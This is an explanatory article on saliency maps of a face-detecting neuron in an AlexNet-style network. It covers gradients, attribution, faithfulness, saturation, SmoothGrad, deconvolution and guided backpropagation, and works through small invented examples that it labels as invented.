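# Saliency maps of a face-detecting neuron and whether they are faithful

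## What is a face-detecting neuron, and what does a saliency map of it claim?

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it matters to some number inside a neural network. The number is usually the network's score for a class, such as "Pomeranian" or "car wheel", but it can also be the output of a single neuron partway through the network. Some of those neurons respond strongly to faces. For a portrait, the map of such a neuron may highlight the eyes and mouth, or it may show something more specific, such as that darker eyes and rosier lips would raise the neuron's output. Researchers call a map faithful when the information it gives about the network matches what the network computes.

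A saliency map of a face-detecting neuron combines two lines of research. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a teaching chapter, distinguishes salience mapping, which traces how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, from neuron interpretation, which looks for human meanings for the neurons in between. Both grew after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues published AlexNet, a classifier that beat its rivals in a contest built around ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's computation was long and hard to follow, and its inputs, single pixels, meant little on their own, so anyone who wanted to understand the network had to analyse it after training.

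### From pixels to channels

AlexNet is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Its input is a colour photograph stored as a 227 by 227 by 3 block of numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. The first layer has 96 filters, each an 11 by 11 by 3 block of 363 learned weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and records the sum. It then shifts the filter four pixels and repeats the calculation. In the worked example in CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of Stanford course notes, the filter fits in (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down, so each filter produces a 55 by 55 grid of numbers.

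Each number in such a grid is a unit, or neuron, and the value it takes for a given image is its activation. The whole grid is a channel. All 3,025 units of a first-layer channel share one set of weights and differ only in the patch they cover. Before passing the numbers on, the network applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. At some points it also pools, shrinking each grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer's filters then run over the whole stack of channels below them instead of over raw pixels. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them until the final class scores agree with the labels on the training images.

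The word "neuron" is ambiguous here. *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, distinguishes a neuron, which has a layer, a channel and a position, from a channel, which covers every position. People who talk about "the face neuron" often mean a channel, which is one face filter repeated across the image. A saliency map explains a single number, so whoever draws it has to choose a position, such as the one where the channel responds most strongly, or combine the positions.

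A unit can depend on only part of the image. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, defines a unit's receptive field as all the elements in earlier layers that may affect its value. Traced back to the pixels, this region widens with depth, but much of it hardly matters in practice. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the difference on networks with AlexNet's architecture. For each unit they took the images that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, every copy with a random patch 11 pixels square in a different place. They recorded how far the activation moved in each case, then averaged the results to find the region that really had an effect. For their ImageNet-trained network the widths, in pixels, came out as follows ("conv" stands for a convolutional layer and "pool" for a pooling step):

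| Layer | Channels | Grid | Width the architecture allows | Width measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 70.3 |

Layer conv5 lies between the last two rows. Its units have a field 163 pixels wide, but the part that matters is probably less than half of that. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) explains the same pattern mathematically, showing that influence within the field approaches a bell curve. A map of a deep unit will therefore tend to cluster around the unit's own position, whatever the unit detects. If the chosen unit already sits over a face, a bright blob there is weak evidence that the unit detects faces.

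### Channel 151 and its name

The standard example of a face detector comes from Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. They trained a near copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes do not include faces. Yet channel 151 of its conv5 layer, which has 256 channels of 13 by 13 units, responded to human faces, to a cat's face and to the faces of lions in a photograph. Their explanation is that many ImageNet pictures happen to contain faces, and that a face gives useful partial information about the class. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that a network trained only to distinguish kinds of scene developed detectors for objects that no label named.

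The channel is called a face detector because the nine training patches that activated it most were all human faces. Yosinski and colleagues also tested it live by moving about in front of a webcam, and found that it kept responding despite changes in scale, pose, lighting and context. They drew similar conclusions about the layer's detectors from feature visualizations, which are images that a program synthesizes to increase a channel's activation.

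All this is good evidence that faces activate the channel, but much weaker evidence that nothing else does. Yosinski and colleagues described channel 2 of the same layer as responding most strongly to dog faces, based on its top nine images. On a webcam picture, however, the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. None of the top nine images contained a flower, although the synthesized images partly revealed this response. Nine patches from a training set of 1.3 million photographs sample only the extreme end of a channel's responses, so channel 151 could have a second trigger that nobody showed to the camera.

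Other researchers have measured how well such names fit. Zhou and colleagues showed paid online workers the 60 images that most activated a unit, asked for a common theme, and counted how many of the images fitted it. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the images fitted, but this test covered only the top images. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) instead compares units with labelled regions in images, and matches the 512 units of one layer to 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The threshold for a match was low, since the overlap between a unit's regions and the concept's had to reach only 4% of their combined area. The evidence for channel 151 is a demonstration, with no error rate. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) criticises such interpretations more generally because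 they typically rely on visual inspection by the people who invented the method.

Even if a channel is correctly called a face detector, we still don't know which parts of a face activate it. Zhou and colleagues point out that eyes, nose and mouth are parts that people have words for, and that the parts that matter for recognition may be different. To find out, we have to trace the channel's activation back to the pixels.

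### What the toolbox shows

Yosinski and colleagues released their software as the Deep Visualization Toolbox. It runs a photograph or a webcam feed through the network and displays all of a layer's channels at once. Conv5 appears as 256 small grey squares, one per channel, each a 13 by 13 grid of activations. When the user selects a channel, its square is enlarged to show roughly where in the picture the channel is responding. Beside it are the nine training patches that activate the channel most and nine synthesized images. A program makes each synthesized image by starting from some initial picture and repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the activation. Blurring and other constraints keep the result recognizable, so how natural it looks depends partly on them.

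These pictures describe the channel in general, so they stay the same whatever is in front of the camera. They are also too slow to compute live. Finding the top nine images for all units took 40 hours, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the software's documentation.

The backward maps, by contrast, concern the image at hand. The software starts at the selected unit and works back through the layers to the pixels. In backpropagation mode, it computes the gradient, the rate at which the unit's activation changes as each pixel value changes slightly. In deconvolution mode, it uses the method from Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It sets every other activation in the layer to zero, then sends the remaining one back through the filters in reverse, dropping negative values along the way. Because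 the two modes calculate different things, they can produce different maps for the same unit and photograph even if neither contains a mistake.

### Three questions a map may answer

Suppose channel 151 responds strongly to a portrait. The gradient measures the channel's sensitivity, which is how small changes to the portrait would strengthen or weaken that response. Attribution identifies which pixels account for the response it already has. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity analysis addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than the more basic question of what makes it a car.

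Sensitivity and attribution can rank the same pixels in opposite orders. Suppose a unit's activation is a weighted sum of two pixels. Pixel A has weight 1 and value 6, and pixel B has weight 4 and value 0.5, so the activation is 6 + 2 = 8. The activation is more sensitive to B, because raising B by one adds 4 while raising A by one adds only 1. Attribution ranks A higher, because A supplies 6 of the 8. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) makes the same point for linear models in general, where sensitivity depends only on the weight, while a decomposition multiplies the weight by the pixel's value.

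To find which pixels are necessary for the activation, one has to remove pixels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes methods that search for the smallest set of pixels whose deletion or blurring affects the output most. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give exact definitions. A set of pixels is necessary if masking only that set changes the classification, and sufficient if the classification stays the same when everything else is masked. In both cases the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same condition.

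An attribution can also give credit to an input that isn't necessary. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two values, as max pooling does, and each eye supplies a value of 5. Covering one eye leaves the activation at 5, while covering both drops it to zero. Neither eye is necessary by itself and either is sufficient, but an attribution still has to divide the 5 between them. In a real network, Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for a picture to be classified as a ladybug, but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the classification to a newt.

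Their definitions concern class labels, which a unit doesn't have, but the idea also applies to activations once someone sets a tolerance for how much the activation may change. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) counts a set of pixels as sufficient if the average output stays within a chosen distance of the original when those pixels are fixed and the others are drawn from a reference distribution. This definition works for an activation without modification, though the result will depend on the chosen distance and the reference distribution.

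In practice, these questions are easy to confuse. Yosinski and colleagues defined a pixel's contribution to an activation as the change in the activation when the pixel is set to zero, which in their network means replacing it with the training set's average at that position. Measuring this for one image takes a separate run of the network for each of its 51,529 pixels. They found that too slow, so they multiplied each pixel's value by its gradient instead. This shortcut is exact for the weighted sum of A and B but not for the pair of eyes.

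### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation. The paper is about language models, but these terms are now common for images too. It treats a heat map as a testable claim about which inputs matter. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines a faithful map as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. But "influence" can mean any of the three things above, so each needs its own standard.

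A map of sensitivity is faithful if it predicts the effect of small changes to the image. The sum of each pixel's score times the change in that pixel should match the change in the neuron's activation. A correctly computed gradient passes this test by definition when the changes are small enough, except at the exact points where a ReLU switches on or off. We still have to find out how small the changes must be.

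For attribution, the scores should add up to the activation, or to its difference from the activation on a reference image called the baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) calls this completeness. This requirement is weak on its own, since a map that assigns the whole total to the top left pixel also meets it. The scores must also be related to how each pixel affects the activation, and that relation can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

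If the marked pixels are necessary, removing them should make the activation collapse, while removing the same number of other pixels should reduce it much less. But the result can depend on how the pixels are removed. Poolpol and colleagues blacked out parts of breast scans in the order each map recommended, and the best map barely beat a random order (0.346 against 0.355, where lower is better). When they instead excluded the same parts from the network's internal computation, the gap widened to 0.336 against 0.512. Those are class scores from a transformer, a type of network that allows parts of the input to be excluded this way. AlexNet doesn't, so a test on channel 151 always has to replace the removed pixels with something.

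A map can meet one of these standards and still mislead a reader who has another in mind. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, construct a case with two inputs, where the first is the quantity to detect plus a disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone. The best detector subtracts the second input from the first, with weights 1 and −1. In a face unit, the disturbance might be the room lighting and the second input the brightness of a wall. A gradient map would then mark the wall as strongly as the face. The map would be correct about sensitivity, because brightening only the wall lowers the activation, even though the wall contains no trace of the face.

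Most people would call that map wrong on sight, which is why judging maps by eye is unreliable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should have no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was right would not need it. Judging by eye can also miss differences between methods. In an example from Poolpol and colleagues, every map designed to explain a particular class highlighted the malignant lesion on a scan, yet the methods' removal scores across the test set ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. Comparing a map with an outline of the object is more systematic but still doesn't test faithfulness. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can fit the outline without being faithful, and that a faithful map can miss the outline if the model uses the surroundings. Because channel 151 is already known as the face detector, a face-shaped map is easily taken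 as confirmation. But if the channel partly relied on collars or hairlines, a faithful map would highlight those too, and would look wrong.

Because an explanation simplifies the computation, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that some input will always expose a mismatch between the two. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This question is manageable for a single unit such as channel 151, which takes 169 values on any photograph. Anyone with the network's weights can alter the pixels and recompute those values.

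## What does it mean that darker eyes and rosier lips would raise the activation?

For one particular photograph, the gradient of the unit's activation is negative with respect to eye brightness and positive with respect to lip redness. Slightly darkening the eyes or reddening the lips would therefore raise the activation. This claim describes the unit's sensitivity only for images very close to the photograph.

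The darker eyes and rosier lips are an illustration, not a finding that Yosinski and colleagues report for channel 151, but lecturers have interpreted similar pictures this way. *Understanding and visualizing ConvNets*, notes on a 2016 lecture in Stanford's CS231n course, describes a picture in which a human face appears red, and explains that making the face redder would have a "locally positive effect" on the neuron. Levine's slides for a Berkeley course, *Generating Images from CNNs*, give the example of eyes that would raise a unit's activation if they were bluer. The Stanford picture comes from a deconvolution, which isn't strictly a gradient, but a plain gradient does justify this kind of statement.

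### From the unit back to the pixels

Measuring the gradient by changing one colour value at a time would take 154,587 extra runs of the network for a single photograph. Backpropagation gets the same numbers from one run forward and one run backward.

Backpropagation is also the standard way to train a network. In training, it calculates how the network's error changes with each weight, and the training program then adjusts the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. Training doesn't need that last step, so some software leaves it out. Yosinski (2015) warns in the documentation for the *Deep Visualization Toolbox* that the underlying library skips it by default, and the toolbox's backward picture is then plain grey.

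The software first runs the network forward and stores every activation. It then sets the gradient in the chosen unit's layer to 1 for that unit and 0 for all the others. The 1 is the rate at which the unit's activation changes with respect to itself. Layer conv5 has 256 × 13 × 13 = 43,264 units, so a map of one unit in channel 151 starts from a single 1 and 43,263 zeros. Putting a 1 at all 169 positions of the channel would instead give the gradient of the channel's total activation.

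From there the software works backward one layer at a time, using rules that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out for each kind of step:

- At a convolution, each input receives the gradients of all the units that use it, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and adds them up.
- At a ReLU, the gradient passes through if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward run, and becomes zero otherwise.
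- At a max-pooling step, the whole gradient goes to the input that had the largest value.

The result is one signed number for each colour value of each pixel. If g stands for these numbers, x for the photograph and d for a small change to it, then

a(x + d) ≈ a(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + g₃d₃ + …

This first-order approximation is exact in a network built only from convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, until the change to the image switches a ReLU on or off or switches which input a pooling step selects. The network with channel 151 also has normalization layers, which make the activation slightly nonlinear even between switches. The gradient doesn't indicate how far away the next switch is.

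The formula also applies to a change in many pixels at once, such as "rosier lips". It multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel and adds up the products. Suppose the lips cover 400 pixels, and the gradient for red is +0.01 at 220 of them and −0.01 at the other 180. Raising the red value by 1 everywhere on the lips adds 2.2 and subtracts 1.8, so the activation rises by only 0.4. If all 400 gradients had been +0.01, it would have risen by 4. A few strongly red spots in the gradient are therefore poor evidence that redder lips would raise the activation.

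### What absolute values remove

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score. They started with a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network isn't linear, so they used a first-order approximation, with the gradient as the weights. For each pixel, they took the absolute value of the gradient in red, green and blue and kept the largest of the three. They describe the highest-scoring pixels as those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most".

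Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, where a program has to draw a box around the object. Their program used the map to pick out samples of object and background, then separated the two by colour. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on class labels, without boxes. This is fair evidence that gradients of class scores tend to be large on or near the object, although the colour step also contributed to the result. They point out that the calculation works for a unit in any layer, but they didn't repeat the localization test for internal units.

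Taking absolute values discards exactly the information in "darker" and "rosier". The following gradients are invented, but they show the problem:

| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue | What would raise the activation | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | A darker eye | 0.02 |
| Lip | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | A redder lip | 0.02 |
| Lip | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 | A less red lip | 0.02 |

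All three pixels look the same on the map. A map that is bright at the eyes and lips is equally consistent with a unit that responds to dark eyes and red lips and with one that responds to pale eyes and bluish lips.

To keep this information, the software can display the three signed values as a colour, with zero drawn as mid-grey. The eyes then look darker than grey if darkening them would raise the activation. The lips look reddish if making them redder would raise it, and bluish green if making them less red would.

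Dropping the sign can be reasonable. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper about reducing noise in gradient maps, uses absolute values for ImageNet photographs because the direction depends on the context. A ball may be lighter than its background in one photograph and darker in another, so someone who only wants to locate the ball doesn't need the sign. But a claim that darker eyes would raise the activation is about direction, so an absolute map can't support it.

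### A unit small enough to check by hand

Consider an invented unit with three inputs, each between 0 and 1: cheek brightness c, eye brightness e and lip redness r. Its activation is

a = ReLU(2·max(0, c − e) + min(1, 2r) − 0.5)

The first term grows as the eyes get darker relative to the cheeks. The second term grows with the redness of the lips until r reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. For a portrait with c = 0.8, e = 0.3 and r = 0.4, the activation is 1 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.3.

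For the backward pass, min(1, 2r) can be written as the equivalent 1 − ReLU(1 − 2r). The unit then has three ReLUs, one for contrast, one for the lips and one at the output. All three have positive inputs for this portrait, so they pass gradients back unchanged. The software starts with a gradient of 1 at the output. The contrast ReLU has a weight of 2, so it receives a gradient of 2, which becomes +2 for c and −2 for e. The lip ReLU is subtracted, so it receives −1. Inside it, r has a weight of −2, so the gradient for r is (−1) × (−2) = +2.

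These numbers predict that lowering e by 0.1 will raise the activation by 0.2, and it does rise from 1.3 to 1.5. Raising r by 0.1 has the same effect. The table gives the activation and gradients for this portrait and some altered ones:

| Portrait | c | e | r | Activation | Gradient for c | Gradient for e | Gradient for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
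| Darker eyes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Much redder lips | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| No lip colour | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Dim, flat lighting | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Darker eyes would raise this unit's activation, but brighter cheeks would raise it just as much, because the unit responds to the contrast between the two. If brighter light on the whole face raises c and e by the same amount, their effects on the activation cancel. The signed gradient shows this contrast, but dropping the signs gives the cheeks, eyes and lips of the original portrait the same score of 2.

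In the last row, the sum inside the final ReLU is −0.1, so the activation and all the gradients are zero. A saliency map of this portrait would be blank, even though reddening the lips from 0.1 to 0.2 would activate the unit. Taking the gradient before the final ReLU instead gives +2, −2 and +2 again. Likewise, when a photograph leaves a face unit inactive, its map is blank unless the gradient is taken before the final ReLU.

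### Saturation

The much redder lips in the table have a gradient of zero, yet removing their colour lowers the activation from 1.5 to 0.5. Researchers call this saturation, which means that a feature has already raised the activation as far as it can, so small changes to the feature no longer matter. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity to small changes, since slightly redder or paler lips would leave the activation at 1.5, but a blank patch on the map doesn't mean that the lips contribute nothing. A feature may therefore vanish from the map in the photographs that show it most clearly.

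*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) makes this point with a single input. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 1 the gradient method attributes none of the rise to x. The lip term of the invented unit is the same function with 2r in place of x. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a case with two inputs, where the output rises with their sum only until that sum reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to zero also leaves the output unchanged. The pair of eyes combined by a maximum posed the same problem.

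Saturation is common in at least one real network. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random ImageNet photographs from black to their normal brightness. They ran every version through GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier, and recorded the score of the winning class. The score flattened out for all thirty photographs, for most of them at about 20% of normal brightness. The network's last step, the softmax, squeezes the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. The scores flattened before that step too, so the softmax alone doesn't explain the flattening.

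The intermediate layers also saturated, which is more relevant to a face neuron. Sundararajan and colleagues measured how far each layer's activations for a dimmed photograph were from its activations for the original, and this distance also levelled off well before full brightness. This makes saturation likely in a unit like those of channel 151 but doesn't establish it, because the distance covers a whole layer, and an individual unit may keep changing after most of the others have stopped.

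Sundararajan and colleagues also show how saturation can affect a saliency map. GoogLeNet assigned a probability of 0.9938 to the correct class for a photograph of a reflex camera, yet most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. They concluded that the gradients had failed to measure the pixels' importance, which is right if importance means being necessary for the classification. But the gradients could still have measured sensitivity correctly. When a probability is so close to 1, small changes to the pixels hardly affect it, and the map showed only how the pixels compared with one another, so even the brightest pixels on such a map may have almost no effect.

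Their explanation is that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well. If so, better training won't fix the problem. They instead add up the gradients along the path from the black image to the photograph. This produces an attribution, but the result depends on the choice of baseline, which here is the black image.

### Noise and SmoothGrad

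Gradient maps usually look speckled, with bright dots scattered over the face and the background. This may be partly because ReLUs make the gradient jump. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU that outputs max(0, x − 10). As x goes from 9.99 to 10.01, the output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1. In a deep network, a tiny change to the image can switch many ReLUs on or off at once. *SmoothGrad* reports that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person.

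A second explanation is that the network never filters out irrelevant parts of the image. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They covered the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random values, which could not help with classification, and trained a network on these images. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its gradients on the patch were not zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be "untruthful".

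That conclusion depends on what counts as faithful. A nonzero gradient on the patch correctly shows that changing the patch would change the score, because training had not removed the network's sensitivity to the patch's random values. The experiment does show that a bright pixel need not carry useful information, so speckles on the wall behind a face don't prove that a face unit has learned anything about walls.

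The network with channel 151 may have another source of fine speckle. Yosinski and colleagues found that the five first-layer filters that respond to the broadest stripes had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest stripes averaged 5.4. The fine-stripe filters would need larger connecting weights to influence the second layer about as much. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so it would exaggerate fine detail. Yosinski and colleagues offer this as a tentative hypothesis, but it is one of the few explanations that directly concern internal units.

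The other findings come from class scores, and the noise may be milder for a unit in conv5. Kim and colleagues saw the noise build up as the gradient passed down through the layers, and a gradient from conv5 passes through fewer layers than one from a class score. Yosinski and colleagues also found that class probabilities often changed from webcam noise alone, while the lower layers were steadier. But a steady activation can still have an unsteady gradient, as in the example of the ReLU that switches on at 10.

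*SmoothGrad* reduces the speckle by averaging. The program makes n copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each one, computes the gradient for every copy and takes the mean:

smoothed gradient = (1/n) · [g(x + noise₁) + … + g(x + noiseₙ)]

The paper recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

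Averaging also changes what the map measures. In the invented unit, suppose the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the lip redness and leaves the cheeks and eyes alone. At r = 0.7, about 16% of the copies fall below 0.5, where the gradient is 2, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.32 instead of zero. At r = 0.4, some copies rise above 0.5, where the gradient is zero, so the smoothed gradient drops from 2 to about 1.38. With enough copies, these numbers are faithful to the gradient of the average activation over all noisy versions of the photograph. But in both cases they wrongly predict how the unit responds to a slight change in the original photograph.

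This trade may be worth making, because someone who asks about rosier lips probably has a visible change in mind. But the noisy copies aren't realistic variations of a portrait, since the pixels in real lips don't change colour independently. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise also pushes some values outside the permitted range, for example by making a white pixel brighter than white, so some copies aren't valid images. It attributes part of the remaining speckle to these values and puts their share as high as 12.62%.

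A smoother map also isn't necessarily more faithful. *SmoothGrad* itself raises the possibility that the speckles are real and scattered pixels do matter to the network. If so, averaging makes the map easier to look at by removing true information.

### Following the gradient too far

If darker eyes and rosier lips raise the activation a little, repeating such small changes can raise it further. The toolbox synthesizes images this way, adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image at each step. Without further constraints, the activation climbs but the image usually stops looking like anything recognizable. Yosinski and colleagues describe the results as collections of "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns, and common motifs copied without overall structure.

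Extreme values appear because the gradient doesn't account for whether a colour is plausible. After giving the example of bluer eyes, Levine asks what would happen if the blue value were set to 1,000,000,000. As long as the gradient for blue stays positive, the activation keeps rising, even at impossible colour values.

The fine patterns arise because many tiny effects add up. A unit in conv5 can depend on an area of 163 by 163 pixels, or 79,707 colour values. Suppose the gradient has an average size of 0.001 per brightness level, on a scale of 256 levels. By the first-order formula, moving every value one level in the direction that raises the activation would add about 80 to it, and nobody would see the difference in the image. CS231n uses the same arithmetic to explain how imperceptible changes can make a classifier label a school bus an ostrich, and notes that such changes also work on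 simple linear classifiers. Reddening the lips alters only a few hundred pixels, so it would be a much more conspicuous way to raise the activation by the same amount.

To keep their images recognizable, Yosinski and colleagues shrank large pixel values, blurred the image between steps, and set pixels to zero if their values or their estimated contributions were small. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four.

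The image with the highest activation need not be the best face, even without invisible patterns or impossible colours. Within the permitted range, the invented unit reaches its maximum of 2.5 when the cheeks are pure white, the eyes are pure black and the lips have a redness of at least 0.5. The original portrait scores 1.3. The formula has no term for a nose or the outline of a head, so a white sheet with two black holes and a red stripe would score higher than any photograph of a person.

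## Do deconvolution and guided backpropagation still show the chosen neuron?

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation each change one rule in the backward pass. This produces much cleaner pictures than the gradient does, often with recognizable eyes and a mouth, but it also makes the picture depend more on the photograph and less on the chosen neuron. A clean face is therefore weak evidence that the neuron detects faces.

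### Three rules at a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus proposed deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to show which input pattern caused a given activation. Their method passes the signal back to the pixels and applies a ReLU at each layer, which sets negative values to zero. They added the ReLU to keep the reconstructed activations non-negative, like the network's own activations. Simonyan and colleagues linked this procedure to computing the gradient. The two methods differ mainly in how they handle the network's ReLUs.

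In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network without pooling layers and found that deconvolution did not produce sharp, recognizable pictures for its higher layers. They then combined deconvolution with ordinary backpropagation, and the resulting method, guided backpropagation, did produce such pictures.

Let z be a ReLU's input in the forward run, and let s be the signal that reaches the same ReLU from the layer above in the backward run. Each method either passes s on unchanged or replaces it with zero:

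| Method | Passes s on when |
|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 |
| Deconvolution | s > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and s > 0 |

In the gradient calculation, a negative signal at a ReLU means that a larger output from that ReLU would lower the chosen unit's activation. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard these signals. Guerzhoy (2017) explains in the lecture slides *Understanding How ConvNets See* that this is because we want to know which features a neuron detects and don't care which pixels suppress it.

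The invented face unit from the gradient example illustrates this. Its activation was ReLU(2·max(0, c − e) + [1 − ReLU(1 − 2r)] − 0.5), where c is cheek brightness, e is eye brightness and r is lip redness. For a portrait whose eyes are paler than the cheeks, with c = 0.3, e = 0.6 and r = 0.4, the contrast term is zero, the lip term is 0.8, and the activation is 0.3.

| ReLU | z | s | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
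|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Contrast | −0.3 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Lips | 0.2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying by the remaining weights gives the three maps:

| Method | Cheeks | Eyes | Lips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Deconvolution | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is accurate for small changes, since only the lips can alter this activation. Deconvolution marks the cheeks and eyes, which currently have no effect, and misses the lips. Guided backpropagation gives a blank map even though the unit is active.

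The lips vanish only because of how the network computes them. It could instead use ReLU(2r) − ReLU(2r − 1), which has the same value for every r between 0 and 1. The ReLU that carries the lip colour would then receive +1 rather than −1, and both modified methods would give the lips +2. Two networks can therefore have identical activations on every image and still produce different guided maps. Their gradients would agree, except exactly where a ReLU switches.

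### The stored pooling positions

Max pooling passes on the largest value in a window but not its position. Zeiler and Fergus's method stores that position during the forward pass, and they call it a switch. If a window holds 1, 7, 3 and 2, the switch is the position of the 7. On the backward pass, the method puts the whole signal at that position and zeros at the other three, as the gradient calculation does.

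The switches come from the photograph, so they carry some of its layout into the map. Zeiler and Fergus point out that the reconstruction from one activation therefore "resembles a small piece of the original input image".

The ReLU rule matters more for the clean look than the switches do. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) compared eight versions of the backward pass on a picture of a trilobite. Only the versions that dropped negative signals recovered its edges. Requiring a positive forward input as well made the picture sharper. The switches helped slightly, but with both ReLU conditions in place, the trilobite was still recognizable when the backward pass ignored the switches and sent each signal to the centre of its pooling window. Springenberg and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while deconvolution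 failed without them.

### Why the pictures look clean

Part of the answer is that dropping negative signals prevents cancellation. A pixel affects a deep unit through many hidden units. In Guerzhoy's example, the same pixel may be evidence for a kitten in one location and against a kitten in another, so its effects on a kitten neuron largely cancel. Dropping the negative signals leaves the positive ones, while many other pixels become exactly zero in the saliency map. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, explains that a pixel stands out only if a path of active ReLUs and positive derivatives connects it to the neuron.

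This explains the lack of speckle, but not why the remaining marks look like the face in the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation partly copies the photograph. They prove this for a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. The network's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero.

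Consider one patch of the photograph. The backward pass adds up the filters at that patch, each multiplied by the signal its unit receives. With many random filters, the sum is close to the number of filters times the average signal times the average filter:

| Method | Average signal | Average filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Zero, because positive and negative signals cancel | A scaled copy of the patch | Noise |
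| Deconvolution | Positive | Zero, because all filters count and they cancel | Noise |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive | A scaled copy of the patch | A copy of the patch |

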